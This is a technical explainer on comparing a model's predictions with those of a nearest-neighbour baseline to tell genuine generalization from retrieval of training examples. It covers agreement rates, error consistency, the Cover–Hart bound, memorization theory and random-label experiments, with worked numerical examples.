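# Comparing a model's predictions with its nearest training examples to detect retrieval

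## What the comparison with nearest training examples measures

Developers train a machine-learning model on examples with known answers, then score it on examples it has not seen. The model may score well because it has learned a rule that holds beyond its training examples, or because it in effect finds the training example most like the new one and returns that example's answer. Nearest-neighbour comparison is a family of methods for telling these apart. The investigator builds a second predictor that only looks up the closest training example and returns its answer, then checks how closely the model's predictions match those of the second predictor.

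A test score alone doesn't show whether a model fitted a rule or retrieved stored examples. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) tested several methods of separating the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, using black-and-white images from the MNIST collection. A convolutional neural network, a common type of learned image classifier, got 98% of the test images right. A program that stored all 60,000 training images and returned the label of the most similar one got 97%.

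### Basic terms

The *training set* consists of the inputs and answers (labels, in a classification task) to which the developer fits the model. The *test set* holds further examples used only for scoring. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives 90% for training and 10% for testing as a typical split. *Held-out data* is the broader term for real examples kept out of training. A *held-out reference* is a batch of these examples used to show how close new data fall to the training set when nothing has been copied.

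A *lookup table* is a predictor that consists only of stored inputs and their answers. Chatterjee builds one by counting how often each possible input occurs in the training data with answer 0 and how often with answer 1. The table stores the more frequent answer, or the result of a coin toss if the counts tie. His worked example has seven training examples, each with an input of three binary digits. The input 000 occurs once with answer 0 and twice with answer 1, so the table returns 1. The input 010 never occurs, so its answer is set by a coin toss. No predictor can make fewer errors on the training data than such a table, but it is close to useless on other inputs. There are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so with 60,000 training examples, coin tosses would fill nearly every row.

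The *nearest-neighbour baseline* can answer an input that isn't stored by finding the closest stored example and returning its answer. Cover and Hart (1967) studied this rule in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*. Given stored pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) and a distance d, the baseline picks the i for which d(x, xᵢ) is smallest and outputs yᵢ. With k neighbours instead of one, it returns their majority vote, or their average if the answers are numbers. Distance between raw inputs is often a poor guide to similarity, since two photographs of the same dog may have few pixels in common. Investigators therefore often measure distance between *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent the inputs, usually taken from an inner layer of a neural network.

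*Retrieval* means producing an output by recalling a stored example or its answer, with little or no adaptation to the new input. A *genuine learner* is a model whose answers to new inputs come from a rule fitted to the data rather than from one stored answer. *Memorization* is a looser thing than retrieval: the storing of information specific to individual training examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, made it exact for labels. Train the model many times with example i in the training set and many times without it, and take the difference:

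mem(i) = Pr[correct label on xᵢ, trained with i] − Pr[correct label on xᵢ, trained without i]

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because the example was in its training data. Other papers define memorization differently. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), which deals with copyright and generative AI, limits the term to output that reproduces a sizeable part of a training example almost exactly. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization in large language models, defines it only as "learning that involves only little generalization" and acknowledges that the field has no clear line between memorization and generalization.

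A model can memorize some examples and still learn rules that apply to new ones. In one experiment in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026), the training set held 6,144 images, of which 1,228 were automobiles with random labels that no rule could predict. Networks that learned their own image features did better on the regular images and could still recall the random labels. Evidence that a model has stored particular examples therefore does not show that it answers new questions by retrieving them.

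### A worked case with six stored points

Suppose the training set records the hours of study and exam results of six students. Those who studied for 1, 3 and 4 hours failed, and those who studied for 2, 8 and 9 hours passed. The student who passed after 2 hours is the exception.

One predictor fits a rule of the form "pass from h hours upward" and picks the h with the fewest errors on the six students. Any h between 4 and 8 gives one error, on the two-hour student, and any other h gives at least two, so the predictor uses the midpoint, 6 hours. The other predictor stores the six students in a table and returns the result of whichever one is closest in hours. Six new students then sit the exam.

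| Hours | Real result | Closest stored student | Table's answer | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | fail | 1 hour, fail | fail | fail |
| 1.8 | fail | 2 hours, pass | **pass** | fail |
| 2.3 | pass | 2 hours, pass | pass | **fail** |
| 3.4 | fail | 3 hours, fail | fail | fail |
| 7.5 | pass | 8 hours, pass | pass | pass |
| 8.8 | pass | 9 hours, pass | pass | pass |

Each predictor gets five of six students right (the errors are in bold). They agree on four students and differ on the two at 1.8 and 2.3 hours, on either side of the odd student. If we didn't know how a third model worked, its answers at 1.2, 3.4, 7.5 and 8.8 hours wouldn't help us find out, because both methods produce those answers. If it answered "pass" at 1.8 hours, it would be making an error that the cut-off rule would not make and that one stored student explains.

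The same six students show how retrieval and memorization differ. Removing the two-hour student from the table leaves the students at 1 and 3 hours as the closest, and both failed. The table then gets the two-hour student wrong, so Feldman's measure is 1. If the eight-hour student is removed instead, the nine-hour student provides the same answer, so the measure is 0, although the table retrieves a stored answer in both cases. The two-hour student also illustrates Feldman's larger point. That student may be a fluke, or may be the first member of a small group who pass on little study, as the new student at 2.3 hours suggests. A learner cannot tell which from one example, but ignoring such examples reduces its accuracy on data with many small groups.

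### Scores, outputs and distances

Published work runs together three comparisons that answer different questions.

A *score comparison* tests whether the baseline does as well as the model. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) reports one for factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people put to a search engine, a trained language model called BART gave the exact reference answer 26.5% of the time. Returning the answer to the most similar training question did so 26.7% of the time. A program with almost no capacity to generalize can therefore earn BART's score on this test, so the score is not evidence of a greater capacity. The comparison does not show how BART reaches its answers, because two programs can earn equal scores with different answers. In the student example, the scores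 are equal but a third of the answers differ.

A model that clearly beats the baseline is doing something that this particular lookup does not, though a lookup with a better distance might do as well. In *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem for networks that infer an object's three-dimensional shape from one picture. They computed the score of an "oracle" that always picks the training shape closest to the correct answer. The oracle can't be used in practice because it needs the correct answer to search, but no method that returns a stored shape whole can score higher. A network that does score higher must be producing shapes that are not in the training set. The networks they tested scored well below the oracle, and below an ordinary retrieval baseline too. The paper also claims that the networks recognize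 objects rather than reconstruct them, partly because the networks and the retrieval methods have similar distributions of scores within most object classes. This similarity is limited evidence, because two methods can have identical score distributions and succeed on different objects.

An *output comparison* tests, for each input, whether the model gives the neighbour's answer. Its basic measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of test inputs on which the model and the nearest-neighbour baseline give the same output. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, write it as P_SAME, the probability that the network and the nearest-neighbour classifier predict the same label.

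Raw agreement misleads when both predictors are accurate. Chatterjee's two programs, at 98% and 97%, can differ on at most 5% of the images, whatever their methods. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this in a measure that they call error consistency. If two predictors with accuracies p₁ and p₂ err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of items equal to

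c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and the corrected score is κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_obs is the share actually observed. Zero means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the two err on exactly the same items. For the students, both accuracies are 5/6, so c_exp is 26/36, or 0.72. The table and the rule coincide on 4/6, or 0.67, which gives κ = −0.2: slightly less overlap than chance. A model that copied the table's every answer would have κ = 1 with the same test score.

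*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that κ is undefined when both predictors are perfect, is zero when exactly one of them is, and cannot be high when their accuracies are far apart. κ also records only whether each answer is right or wrong. With a thousand possible labels, two predictors can give different wrong answers to the same input, and κ still counts this as agreement. A search for retrieval should therefore check whether the model gives the neighbour's own wrong answer. Even complete agreement does not prove a shared method. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort, which return the same list by different steps.

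A *distance comparison* tests whether a model's outputs lie closer to the training data than fresh real data do. It is useful for models that generate images, text or movements, where there may be no right answer to score against. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) uses the probability that a random generated sample lies farther from its nearest training example than a random held-out sample does. This probability is one half for a generator that matches the real distribution. If it is well below one half, the generator is copying. For example, the six new students lie 0.2 to 0.5 hours from their nearest stored student, 0.3 on average. If a generator of imaginary students produced 2.01, 3.98 and 9.01 hours, these would lie only 0.01 to 0.02 hours from their nearest stored student. The generated student would be closer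 in all 18 pairings with the new students, so the estimated probability would be zero.

Some papers instead use a *distance ratio*, whose meaning depends on the denominator. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) divides each generated sample's distance to the nearest training example by its distance to the nearest held-out example. With the two reference sets matched in size and make-up, the ratios centred on 1, and 49.8% and 50.0% fell below 1 for the two networks tested, as they should for a generator that does not copy. The matching is essential because a larger set tends to contain a closer neighbour. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses no held-out data. It divides the distance from a robot's movement to the closest training movement by the distance between that training movement and the second-closest, then subtracts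 the result from 1. An exact replay scores 1, and a movement halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. A robot that perfectly replays the wrong demonstration also scores 1, because the score measures only recall.

### The choices behind every comparison

These numbers mean little unless the investigator states which stored examples the baseline searches. They should be the examples the model trained on, but in published baselines they sometimes are not. In *Evaluating Hierarchy-Aware Deep Learning for the Recognition of Tironian Notes* (2026), a study of a Latin shorthand, the searchable gallery holds standard symbols, handwritten training samples, and also the validation samples, which developers normally keep for tuning. Including validation samples is reasonable if the baseline is meant to score well, but in a test for retrieval they could supply answers that the model never had the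 chance to store. Lewis and colleagues had the reverse problem with one large model. It had trained on about 10% more questions than their overlap analysis covered, so some of its recall could have been mistaken for generalization.

The choice of distance can change the result as much as the choice of model. When Lewis and colleagues matched questions by shared words, weighted by rarity, instead of by embeddings, the baseline's score on Natural Questions fell from 26.7% to 22.2%, and BART would have appeared to score well above lookup. For images, *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) reports that neighbours found by comparing pixels often change under even minor noise, and it uses features from a network's second-to-last layer instead.

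Those features make the comparison circular when they come from the model under test. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) measured how often a network and a single-nearest-neighbour classifier gave the same label, using each of the network's layers in turn to define distance, and found that agreement rose from the first layer to the last. The last layers have already grouped inputs by the label the network is about to give, so high agreement there is almost guaranteed and is much weaker evidence of retrieval than the same agreement would be with an embedding from an unrelated model.

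The number of neighbours, k, affects how closely the baseline resembles retrieval. With k = 1, it returns one stored answer, which is retrieval in the strict sense. With larger k, odd examples get outvoted and the baseline starts to behave like a smooth rule. In the student example, the table's predictions match the cut-off rule's on four of the six new students with k = 1, and on all six with k = 3, because the two-hour student is then always outvoted. Cohen and colleagues used k = 30 throughout, so their agreement rates are not evidence that a network returns the answer of any single training image.

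Distances and agreement both need a reference value for comparison. For distances, it is the held-out reference. For errors, the chance formula is a start, but it assumes that errors are independent, which is a poor model of trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks of different designs err on many of the same images, far more than chance would give. A better reference for agreement is a *control learner*, a model known to have trained normally on the same data. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, give some evidence that one such model can stand for others. The image classifiers they trained on true labels were very similar regardless of random starting point, size or architecture, while classifiers trained on random labels differed even between two runs of the same design. If a suspect model agrees with the nearest-neighbour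 baseline on 94% of test inputs and the control learner agrees with it on 93%, only the one-point difference needs explaining, and on a small test set it may be noise.

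## How often a genuine learner should agree with its nearest neighbour

A control learner might agree with the nearest-neighbour baseline on 93% of test inputs without retrieving anything, because similar inputs tend to have the same correct answer. The expected agreement depends on how noisy the labels are and how closely the stored examples surround each new input. For very large training sets, it follows from a nearly sixty-year-old result.

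### The limit for dense data

Cover and Hart worked out how often the baseline errs as the number of stored examples grows without limit. They compared its error rate, R, with the *Bayes error*, R*, which is the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach. R* is above zero when the same input can occur with different labels. If 95% of the students who study for seven hours pass and 5% fail, even a predictor that knows these percentages will be wrong about one such student in twenty. With K possible labels, the result is

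R* ≤ R ≤ R*(2 − K·R*/(K − 1))

With enough data, then, returning the closest stored answer causes at most twice as many errors as the best possible method.

The bound follows from the error at a single input x, where the K labels occur with probabilities p₁ to p_K. The best possible classifier gives the most probable label and errs with probability r = 1 − max pᵢ. When the data are dense, the nearest stored example is so close to x that its label has almost the same probabilities. That label is in effect a second draw from the distribution that produced the test label, and the baseline is right when the two draws match, which has probability p₁² + … + p_K². For a given r, this sum is smallest when the K − 1 less likely labels share r equally, which makes it (1 − r)² + r²/(K − 1). The baseline's error at x is therefore at most r(2 − K·r/(K − 1)). Because the slope of this expression falls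 as r grows, variation in r across inputs can only lower its average below its value at R*, the average of r. The upper bound on the baseline's average error is therefore R*(2 − K·R*/(K − 1)).

The best classifier predicts the most probable label, and the nearest neighbour has that label with probability 1 − r. Averaged over all inputs, the two agree at a rate of 1 − R*, which is also the best classifier's accuracy.

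With dense data, the labels of a test point x and its nearest training neighbour come from nearly the same distribution. A classifier whose answer at x does not depend on that neighbour's label should therefore match both labels about equally often, even if it is not the best possible one. This means a genuine learner's rate of agreement with the neighbour's label should be close to its own test accuracy, and agreement well above that accuracy is a reason to suspect retrieval. A lookup table that returns the nearest stored answer, for example, agrees with the nearest-neighbour baseline 100% of the time, whatever its accuracy.

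Label noise makes retrieval easier to detect, although it makes a model less useful. If the labels contain no noise, the best classifier's error rate, R*, is zero. The best classifier and a lookup table then both score 100% and agree on every item, so the comparison cannot distinguish them. With two labels and pure coin-toss noise, R* is one half, and a genuine learner agrees with the nearest-neighbour baseline on half the items, while a lookup table still agrees on all of them.

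Cover and Hart's proof assumed some smoothness in the data. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved the two-label result for every distribution of inputs that consist of a fixed number of numerical measurements. If η(x) is the probability of the first label at x, the baseline's error approaches the average of 2η(1 − η), which is at most 2R*(1 − R*). The exact form shows that the baseline can score differently on two datasets with the same R*. If every label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the baseline's error is 9.5%. If 90% of the inputs have perfectly reliable labels and the other 10% have coin-toss labels, R* is still 5%, but the baseline's error is also 5%. Comparing scores on the second dataset could not distinguish the baseline from the best possible classifier, even though their answers differ on 5% of items.

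Devroye also analysed exact repeats, which are common in text data. If many stored examples have identical inputs and the baseline breaks ties by taking the first in the list, a single label, which may be atypical, decides the answer for every later copy of that input. The error rate then depends on which label happens to come first, even with unlimited data. C. J. Stone had proposed taking a majority vote among all the stored examples that tie for closest, and Devroye proved that this vote approaches the lowest possible error on repeated inputs. The vote is also less like retrieving a single example than the first-in-list rule is, so an investigator should state how the baseline handles ties.

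### A perfect learner on 1,000 test items

Suppose there are two possible labels, the data are dense, and 5% of the labels at every input are wrong, in both the training set and the test set. Each input then has a usual label, which occurs 95% of the time, and an odd label, which occurs 5% of the time. The best classifier always gives the usual label. The expected counts for 1,000 test items are as follows, with halves because they are averages.

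| Test item's label | Neighbour's label | Items | Best classifier | Lookup table | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual | usual | 902.5 | right | right | yes |
| usual | odd | 47.5 | right | wrong | no |
| odd | usual | 47.5 | wrong | wrong | yes |
| odd | odd | 2.5 | wrong | right | no |

The best classifier scores 95% and the lookup table 90.5%, and they agree on 950 items, or 95%. The chance formula from the previous section gives an expected agreement of only about 86.5%, since two predictors with these accuracies that err independently would both be right on 0.95 × 0.905 of the items and both be wrong on 0.05 × 0.095. Treating the 8.5-point excess as evidence of retrieval would be a mistake, because the classifier has retrieved nothing.

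A classifier can also give the same wrong answer as its nearest neighbour without copying it. The neighbour's label is wrong for the test item in 95 cases, and the best classifier gives the same wrong answer in 47.5 of them. In all of those shared errors, the neighbour has the usual label and the test item is an exception, so the classifier's answer fits the general pattern.

Only the 50 items whose neighbour carries the odd label separate the two predictors. The best classifier repeats the neighbour's label on none of them, and the lookup table repeats it on all 50. These items also help detect a model that only sometimes retrieves. Suppose a model copies its neighbour's label on a random fifth of the items and otherwise gives the best answer. Its agreement rate is 96%, one point above the best classifier's. On 1,000 items, an agreement rate near 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 points,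 so the extra point could easily be noise. But on the 50 items with odd neighbours, this model would repeat about 10 of the odd labels.

An investigator first has to find those 50 items. One way is to look for training examples whose labels differ from those of most nearby training examples. This works only where the data are dense enough for the nearby labels to be trustworthy.

Real data are rarely that dense. In *ResMem*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) analysed a simple problem in which the inputs fill a ball in d dimensions and the answers follow a noise-free linear rule. For pure nearest-neighbour prediction, their bound on the error shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/d), where n is the number of stored examples. Halving this bound takes about 2^d times as much data, or roughly a thousand times as much in ten dimensions. Raw images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A good embedding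 has fewer dimensions that matter, but that doesn't guarantee the data are close to the dense limit.

When neighbours are far away, a genuine learner agrees with them less often than it is correct. Suppose that in the worked example 10% of the test items have a nearest stored example whose usual label differs from their own. The best classifier, which knows the true pattern on both sides, still scores 95%. It agrees with the neighbour on 95% of the items that share their neighbour's usual label and on 5% of the rest, which gives 86% overall. This is close to the chance figure by coincidence, and the two predictors are no more independent than before. An investigator who expected 95% would find a result of 90% reassuring, although it is four points too high. The expected rate therefore has to come from the dataset being tested.

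### Kappa and the assumption of independence

Geirhos and colleagues' error consistency score, κ, is Cohen's kappa, which researchers in psychology and medicine use to compare two people's judgements of the same cases. For the perfect learner and the lookup table above, κ is (0.95 − 0.8645)/(1 − 0.8645), or 0.63. Kappa can also compare the predicted labels rather than whether each prediction is right. If both labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.90. Both values are high, even though the two predictors work in entirely different ways.

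The perfect learner's κ of 0.63 with the baseline is also close to the maximum possible at their accuracies. When one predictor scores 95% and the other 90.5%, they must differ in correctness on at least 4.5% of the items, so κ cannot exceed 0.67.

The independence assumption fails because both predictors are scored against the same test labels. On the 50 test items with odd labels, the best classifier is always wrong and the lookup table is wrong 95% of the time. If the errors were independent, the lookup table would be wrong on only 9.5% of those items. Correcting the test labels but not the training labels raises the best classifier's score to 100% and the lookup table's to 95%. The two still agree on 950 items, since neither predictor's answers have changed, but κ falls from 0.63 to 0. κ calculated on a noisy test set can therefore depend more on the test set than on the models.

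Real models share difficult images as well as noisy test labels. Most classifiers struggle when an image is blurred or shows an object from an unusual angle. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard convolutional networks with people on three sets of altered images: silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On all three sets, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were, even though people were more accurate (75% against 54% on silhouettes). Consistency between networks and people was close to zero on two of the three sets. The networks had different designs, but all were trained on ImageNet photographs. Substantial κ between two ordinary networks is therefore normal.

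To judge whether an observed κ could be due to chance, Geirhos and colleagues simulate many pairs of independent predictors and record the range of κ that results. This range can show that two models agree more than independent ones would, but it can't distinguish retrieval from genuine learning, since genuine learners also agree that much with the baseline. A better comparison is with several control learners trained on the same data. Their agreement with the baseline already reflects the label noise, difficult items and sparse regions, so the investigator doesn't have to model them. The spread among the controls shows how much agreement varies between ordinary training runs.

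The controls should be about as accurate as the suspect model, because agreement tends to rise with accuracy. If the suspect scores 95% and agrees with the baseline on 94% of items, while a control scores 88% and agrees on 87%, the suspect looks seven points too close to its neighbours. But each model's agreement is one point below its accuracy, which might well be true of a genuine learner. The comparison should also report agreement on items with odd neighbours separately, since the overall rate hides it.

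### Numerical answers

When the answers are numbers, exact agreement is rare, so investigators measure distance instead. The reference value must again be chosen carefully. Suppose that each real answer, including the stored one, is a true value plus random error with variance s², and that the true values at the test input and its nearest stored input differ by b. The expected squared distance between the stored answer and a new one depends on the source of the new answer. The last column gives an example with exam marks, where b is 3 marks and s is 6.

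| Source of the new answer | Expected squared distance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect learner | b² + s² | 45 |
| Fresh real answer | b² + 2s² | 81 |

The perfect learner predicts the true value at the test input, so its prediction differs from the stored answer only because of the stored answer's error and the gap between the two true values. A real held-out answer also has its own random error, which puts it farther from the stored answer on average. The perfect learner's predictions are therefore closer to the training answers than real held-out answers are, although it copies nothing. If the gap is zero and the errors are normally distributed, a randomly chosen prediction has only about a 39% chance of being farther from its stored answer than a randomly chosen real answer is. Someone who expected 50%, the rate that suits a generator, would wrongly suspect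 copying.

The held-out reference suits a generator because a good generator's samples have the same scatter as real data. A model that predicts an average lacks this scatter, so the right reference for it is the distance between control learners' predictions and the stored answers. Robot policies can be of either type, so the right reference depends on the policy.

Even control learners will not reach b² + s² exactly, because they estimate the true values from training answers that include the neighbour's. If a learner averages ten stored answers around the test input, all with the same true value, the expected squared distance to any one of them is 0.9s² instead of s². The shortfall shrinks as the learner draws on more examples. Copying has a larger effect. A model that starts at the true value and moves halfway towards the neighbour's answer cuts the squared distance to a quarter, from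 45 to about 11 in the example with exam marks. A distance between zero and that of the control learners therefore roughly indicates how strongly one stored answer influences the output.

### Networks that reproduce wrong labels

A perfect learner ignores the error in any single training label. Developers often train neural networks until they fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found that these networks, called *interpolating classifiers*, reproduce the wrong labels on new data at about the same rate as in the training set.

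In their first experiment, a network was trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, into animals and objects. The researchers relabelled 30% of the cats in the training set as objects, which made about 3% of all training labels wrong. The labels did not identify which animals were cats. After fitting the training set perfectly, the network classified roughly 30% of the cats in the test set as objects and treated other animals more or less normally. The best possible classifier would have labelled every cat an animal, since 70% of the training cats had that label. The network acted more as if it were drawing each cat's label at random, in the training proportions.

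Nakkiran and Bansal propose that this holds for any grouping of the inputs that the same kind of network could learn to recognize from the same amount of data. They call the general idea *distributional generalization*, meaning that a classifier's outputs on new data resemble its outputs on the training data in overall pattern, not only in average error. The idea also applies to data with unaltered labels. AlexNet, an early image network, gets only 56.5% of ImageNet test images right, but it labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, close to the true share of 22.4%, although it is often wrong about which dogs are terriers.

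The proposal has been proved for the single-nearest-neighbour rule, assuming that the neighbours picked for random test inputs are themselves a typical sample of the data. That assumption would fail if a few central examples were picked far too often. A lookup table would therefore also label about 30% of the test cats as objects, if the closest stored example to a cat is nearly always another cat. So neither the error rate for cats nor error patterns summed over whole categories can distinguish a network from a lookup table.

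An item-by-item comparison could show whether the network and the lookup table take their labels from the same stored cats. If they did, they would agree on every cat. If each mislabelled 30% of cats independently, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of them. Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that networks have "local" properties like those of the nearest-neighbour rule, which would put real networks somewhere between the two figures. Their experiments concern rates for whole groups, so they do not establish where. They also warn against treating interpolating classifiers as naive lookup tables, because the memorized labels change the whole boundary the classifier draws between categories.

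In the same work, Nakkiran and Bansal also propose that two classifiers of the same type, trained on separate samples from the same source, agree with each other about as often as each is right. If both score 50% on a problem with ten categories, they should agree on about half the items. They might instead have agreed on far fewer, if each were a noisy version of the truth, or on far more, if they made similar mistakes. In the experiments, the rule held approximately for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and its 100-category counterpart, for kernel methods (a family of classifiers built on similarity to training examples), and for decision trees on 92 smaller tasks, even where accuracy was poor.

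This resembles the dense-data result, in which agreement also equals accuracy, but the reason is less clear. Nakkiran and Bansal found that real test items do not divide neatly into easy ones, which every classifier gets right, and hard ones, on which every classifier guesses at random. Such a division would have explained the equality. They leave the mechanism as an open problem, though they have a proof for the nearest-neighbour rule under stronger assumptions than those for the first proposal. The equality holds only on average, not for each item, and it weakens on data unlike the training data.

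The agreement rule gives another reason to distrust independence as a benchmark. With two labels and accuracy p, the rule implies κ = 1 − 1/(2p), so two classifiers that both score 90.5% would have a κ of about 0.45 even with no training examples in common. A suspect model and its nearest-neighbour baseline share all their training examples, including the wrong labels, so they may agree more than this even if the model isn't looking anything up.

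A control learner must match the suspected model in how completely it fits the training labels as well as in accuracy. Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks stopped early in training, before they had fitted the wrong labels, did not reproduce those labels on test images either. An investigator who used such a network as the control for a fully fitted one could mistake ordinary interpolation for retrieval. Votes by several networks, by many decision trees or by k nearest neighbours tend to cancel out unusual labels and come closer to the best possible classifier. Cohen and colleagues used a vote of this kind as their baseline, and deep networks that generalized well agreed with it almost 100% of the time.

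### Rare cases

On unusual inputs, a good learner may have only one stored example to rely on. Feldman models this mathematically by treating each category as a mixture of many small groups, such as one bird species photographed from one angle. He assumes that a learner cannot reliably predict a group's label until it has seen a member. In many real datasets, the group sizes have a *long tail*, meaning that a few groups are common and a great many are rare. A sample of n examples will then include exactly one member of many groups.

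Some of those single examples, perhaps like the student who passed after two hours, are flukes. Others come from groups that make up about 1/n of the data, which is little for each group but adds up to a lot across all of them. Since the learner cannot tell the two kinds apart, the better policy is to store every one. Feldman puts the cost as

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples not fitted)

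where τ₁ is the share of future data that a group should be expected to make up, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set.

His numerical case uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only members of their group, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A learner that fails to fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate. That lowest rate is about 15% if there are ten equally common categories. The same figures imply that about 8% of new items (0.17 × 0.47) belong to a group with exactly one stored example. For those items, the stored answer is the best available, so a genuine learner and a lookup table should agree.

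The argument extends to some wrong labels. If a group's only training example is mislabelled, the learner cannot detect the error, and it should store the label as long as labels are more likely to be right than wrong. If the group also has many correctly labelled examples, the learner can use them to detect the error, and storing the mislabelled example can do harm. *SoK* points out that during training a mislabelled example looks statistically the same as a useful example of a rare group. A rare example can also strongly influence the model's answer on that example without affecting its answer on any test item, in which case memorizing it brings no benefit.

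Feldman's evidence includes models trained with *differential privacy*, which strictly limits how much any one example can affect the result and so prevents the model from memorizing individual labels. In figures he quotes, private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Such training also adds random noise, which may account for some of the loss.

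Later work has mostly supported the theory, with some doubts about how widely it applies. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports the first direct check of the theory on language tasks, using estimates of how strongly each training example influences the model's predictions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts that study and an earlier one on image classification as confirmation. It also notes that memorizing errors can harm a model when many labels are wrong, and that the theory's settings may not resemble more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) claims that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of features.

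Yang and colleagues showed that deliberately adding a lookup can improve a model. They first train a network, then store the errors it still makes on the training examples. For a new input, they correct the network's answer by adding the stored errors of the nearest neighbours. This improved test results in image classification and next-word prediction. In their linear example, the learned rule alone is too restricted to fit the true pattern, so a fixed amount of error remains however much data it gets. With the correction, that error shrinks to zero in the limit of unlimited data. Such a model depends on particular stored examples and still generalizes better than it would without them.

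Test items whose nearest neighbour has an odd label are informative for the agreement test only when there are many other training examples nearby. If twenty similar training examples have one label and the closest has another, a model that repeats the closest one's label is behaving like a lookup table, or at least like a network that has fitted label noise very locally. If there are no other similar examples, the best learner would repeat that label too.

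## Experiments on classifiers known to have memorized

Researchers can force a classifier to memorize by giving its training images random labels. No rule connects these labels to the images, so a network that predicts every training label correctly must have stored the labels in some form. Experiments on these networks show what results the nearest-neighbour comparison gives when memorization is certain.

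### Agreement in the network's own features

Cohen and colleagues compared networks with a nearest-neighbour baseline on both true and random labels. They trained Wide-ResNet (a deep, accurate network), LeNet (a small early one) and a simple network with one hidden layer on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories with 500 training images each. The baseline searched the network's features, the 640 numbers it computes just before its final layer, and predicted each label by a vote among the 30 nearest training images.

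Besides the agreement rate, P_SAME, they measured the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares probabilities instead of final labels. If the baseline gives label i the probability pᵢ (the share of neighbours with that label) and the network gives it qᵢ, the divergence is

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and large when the network gives almost no probability to a label that many neighbours have.

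With true labels, the baseline had almost the same accuracy as Wide-ResNet, with 95.23% against 95.22% on CIFAR-10 and 78.98% against 78.99% on CIFAR-100. The agreement rate rose during training and approached 100% for the deep network. The divergence followed the same trend on training and test images throughout.

With random labels, the divergences on training and test images moved together until the network had fitted every training label. The divergence then fell towards zero on the training images and rose to a steady higher level on the test images. Cohen and colleagues also forced a network to overfit real labels by training it on only part of the training set, without the standard safeguards of random changes to the images and a penalty on large weights. The same split appeared once the network had memorized its training images, or slightly earlier on CIFAR-100. They concluded that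 neighbour-like behaviour on new data is a sign of generalization.

This conclusion can't hold as a general rule, because a lookup table that returns the nearest stored answer always agrees with the baseline, even if all its labels are random. It could still hold for trained networks, but the evidence is mixed. Another version of the paper by Cohen and colleagues reports how often the baseline and a Wide-ResNet trained on random labels were right together and wrong together. On test images, the match was excellent for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about 0.85 for CIFAR-100. Although these networks had nothing to generalize, they mostly gave test images the same labels as the images' nearest neighbours.

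The two results are compatible because the divergence also depends on confidence. Suppose 18 of the 30 neighbours are cats and 12 are dogs. A network that gives 60% to "cat" and 40% to "dog" has a divergence of zero. A network that gives 99% and 1% has a divergence of about 1.2, although its label is still "cat". Overconfidence on new images could therefore raise the divergence without changing many labels. The difference in divergence between training and test images may be a useful warning of overfitting, but it doesn't show that the network's predictions stopped following the nearest neighbours.

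### Why this agreement is almost built in

The final layer of such a network is a linear classifier. It computes a weighted sum of the 640 features for each label, and the network predicts the label with the highest sum. The earlier layers have already grouped the images by label.

Suppose the features were a single number, the stored cats all lay between −0.5 and 0.5, the stored dogs all lay between 9.5 and 10.5, and the final layer drew its boundary at 5. The single-nearest-neighbour rule has its boundary halfway between the highest cat and the lowest dog, somewhere from 4.5 to 5.5. The network and this baseline can disagree only about new images that land in that range. The agreement rate would be the same whether a new image landed at 0.2 because the network detected whiskers or because the picture resembled one particular stored photograph.

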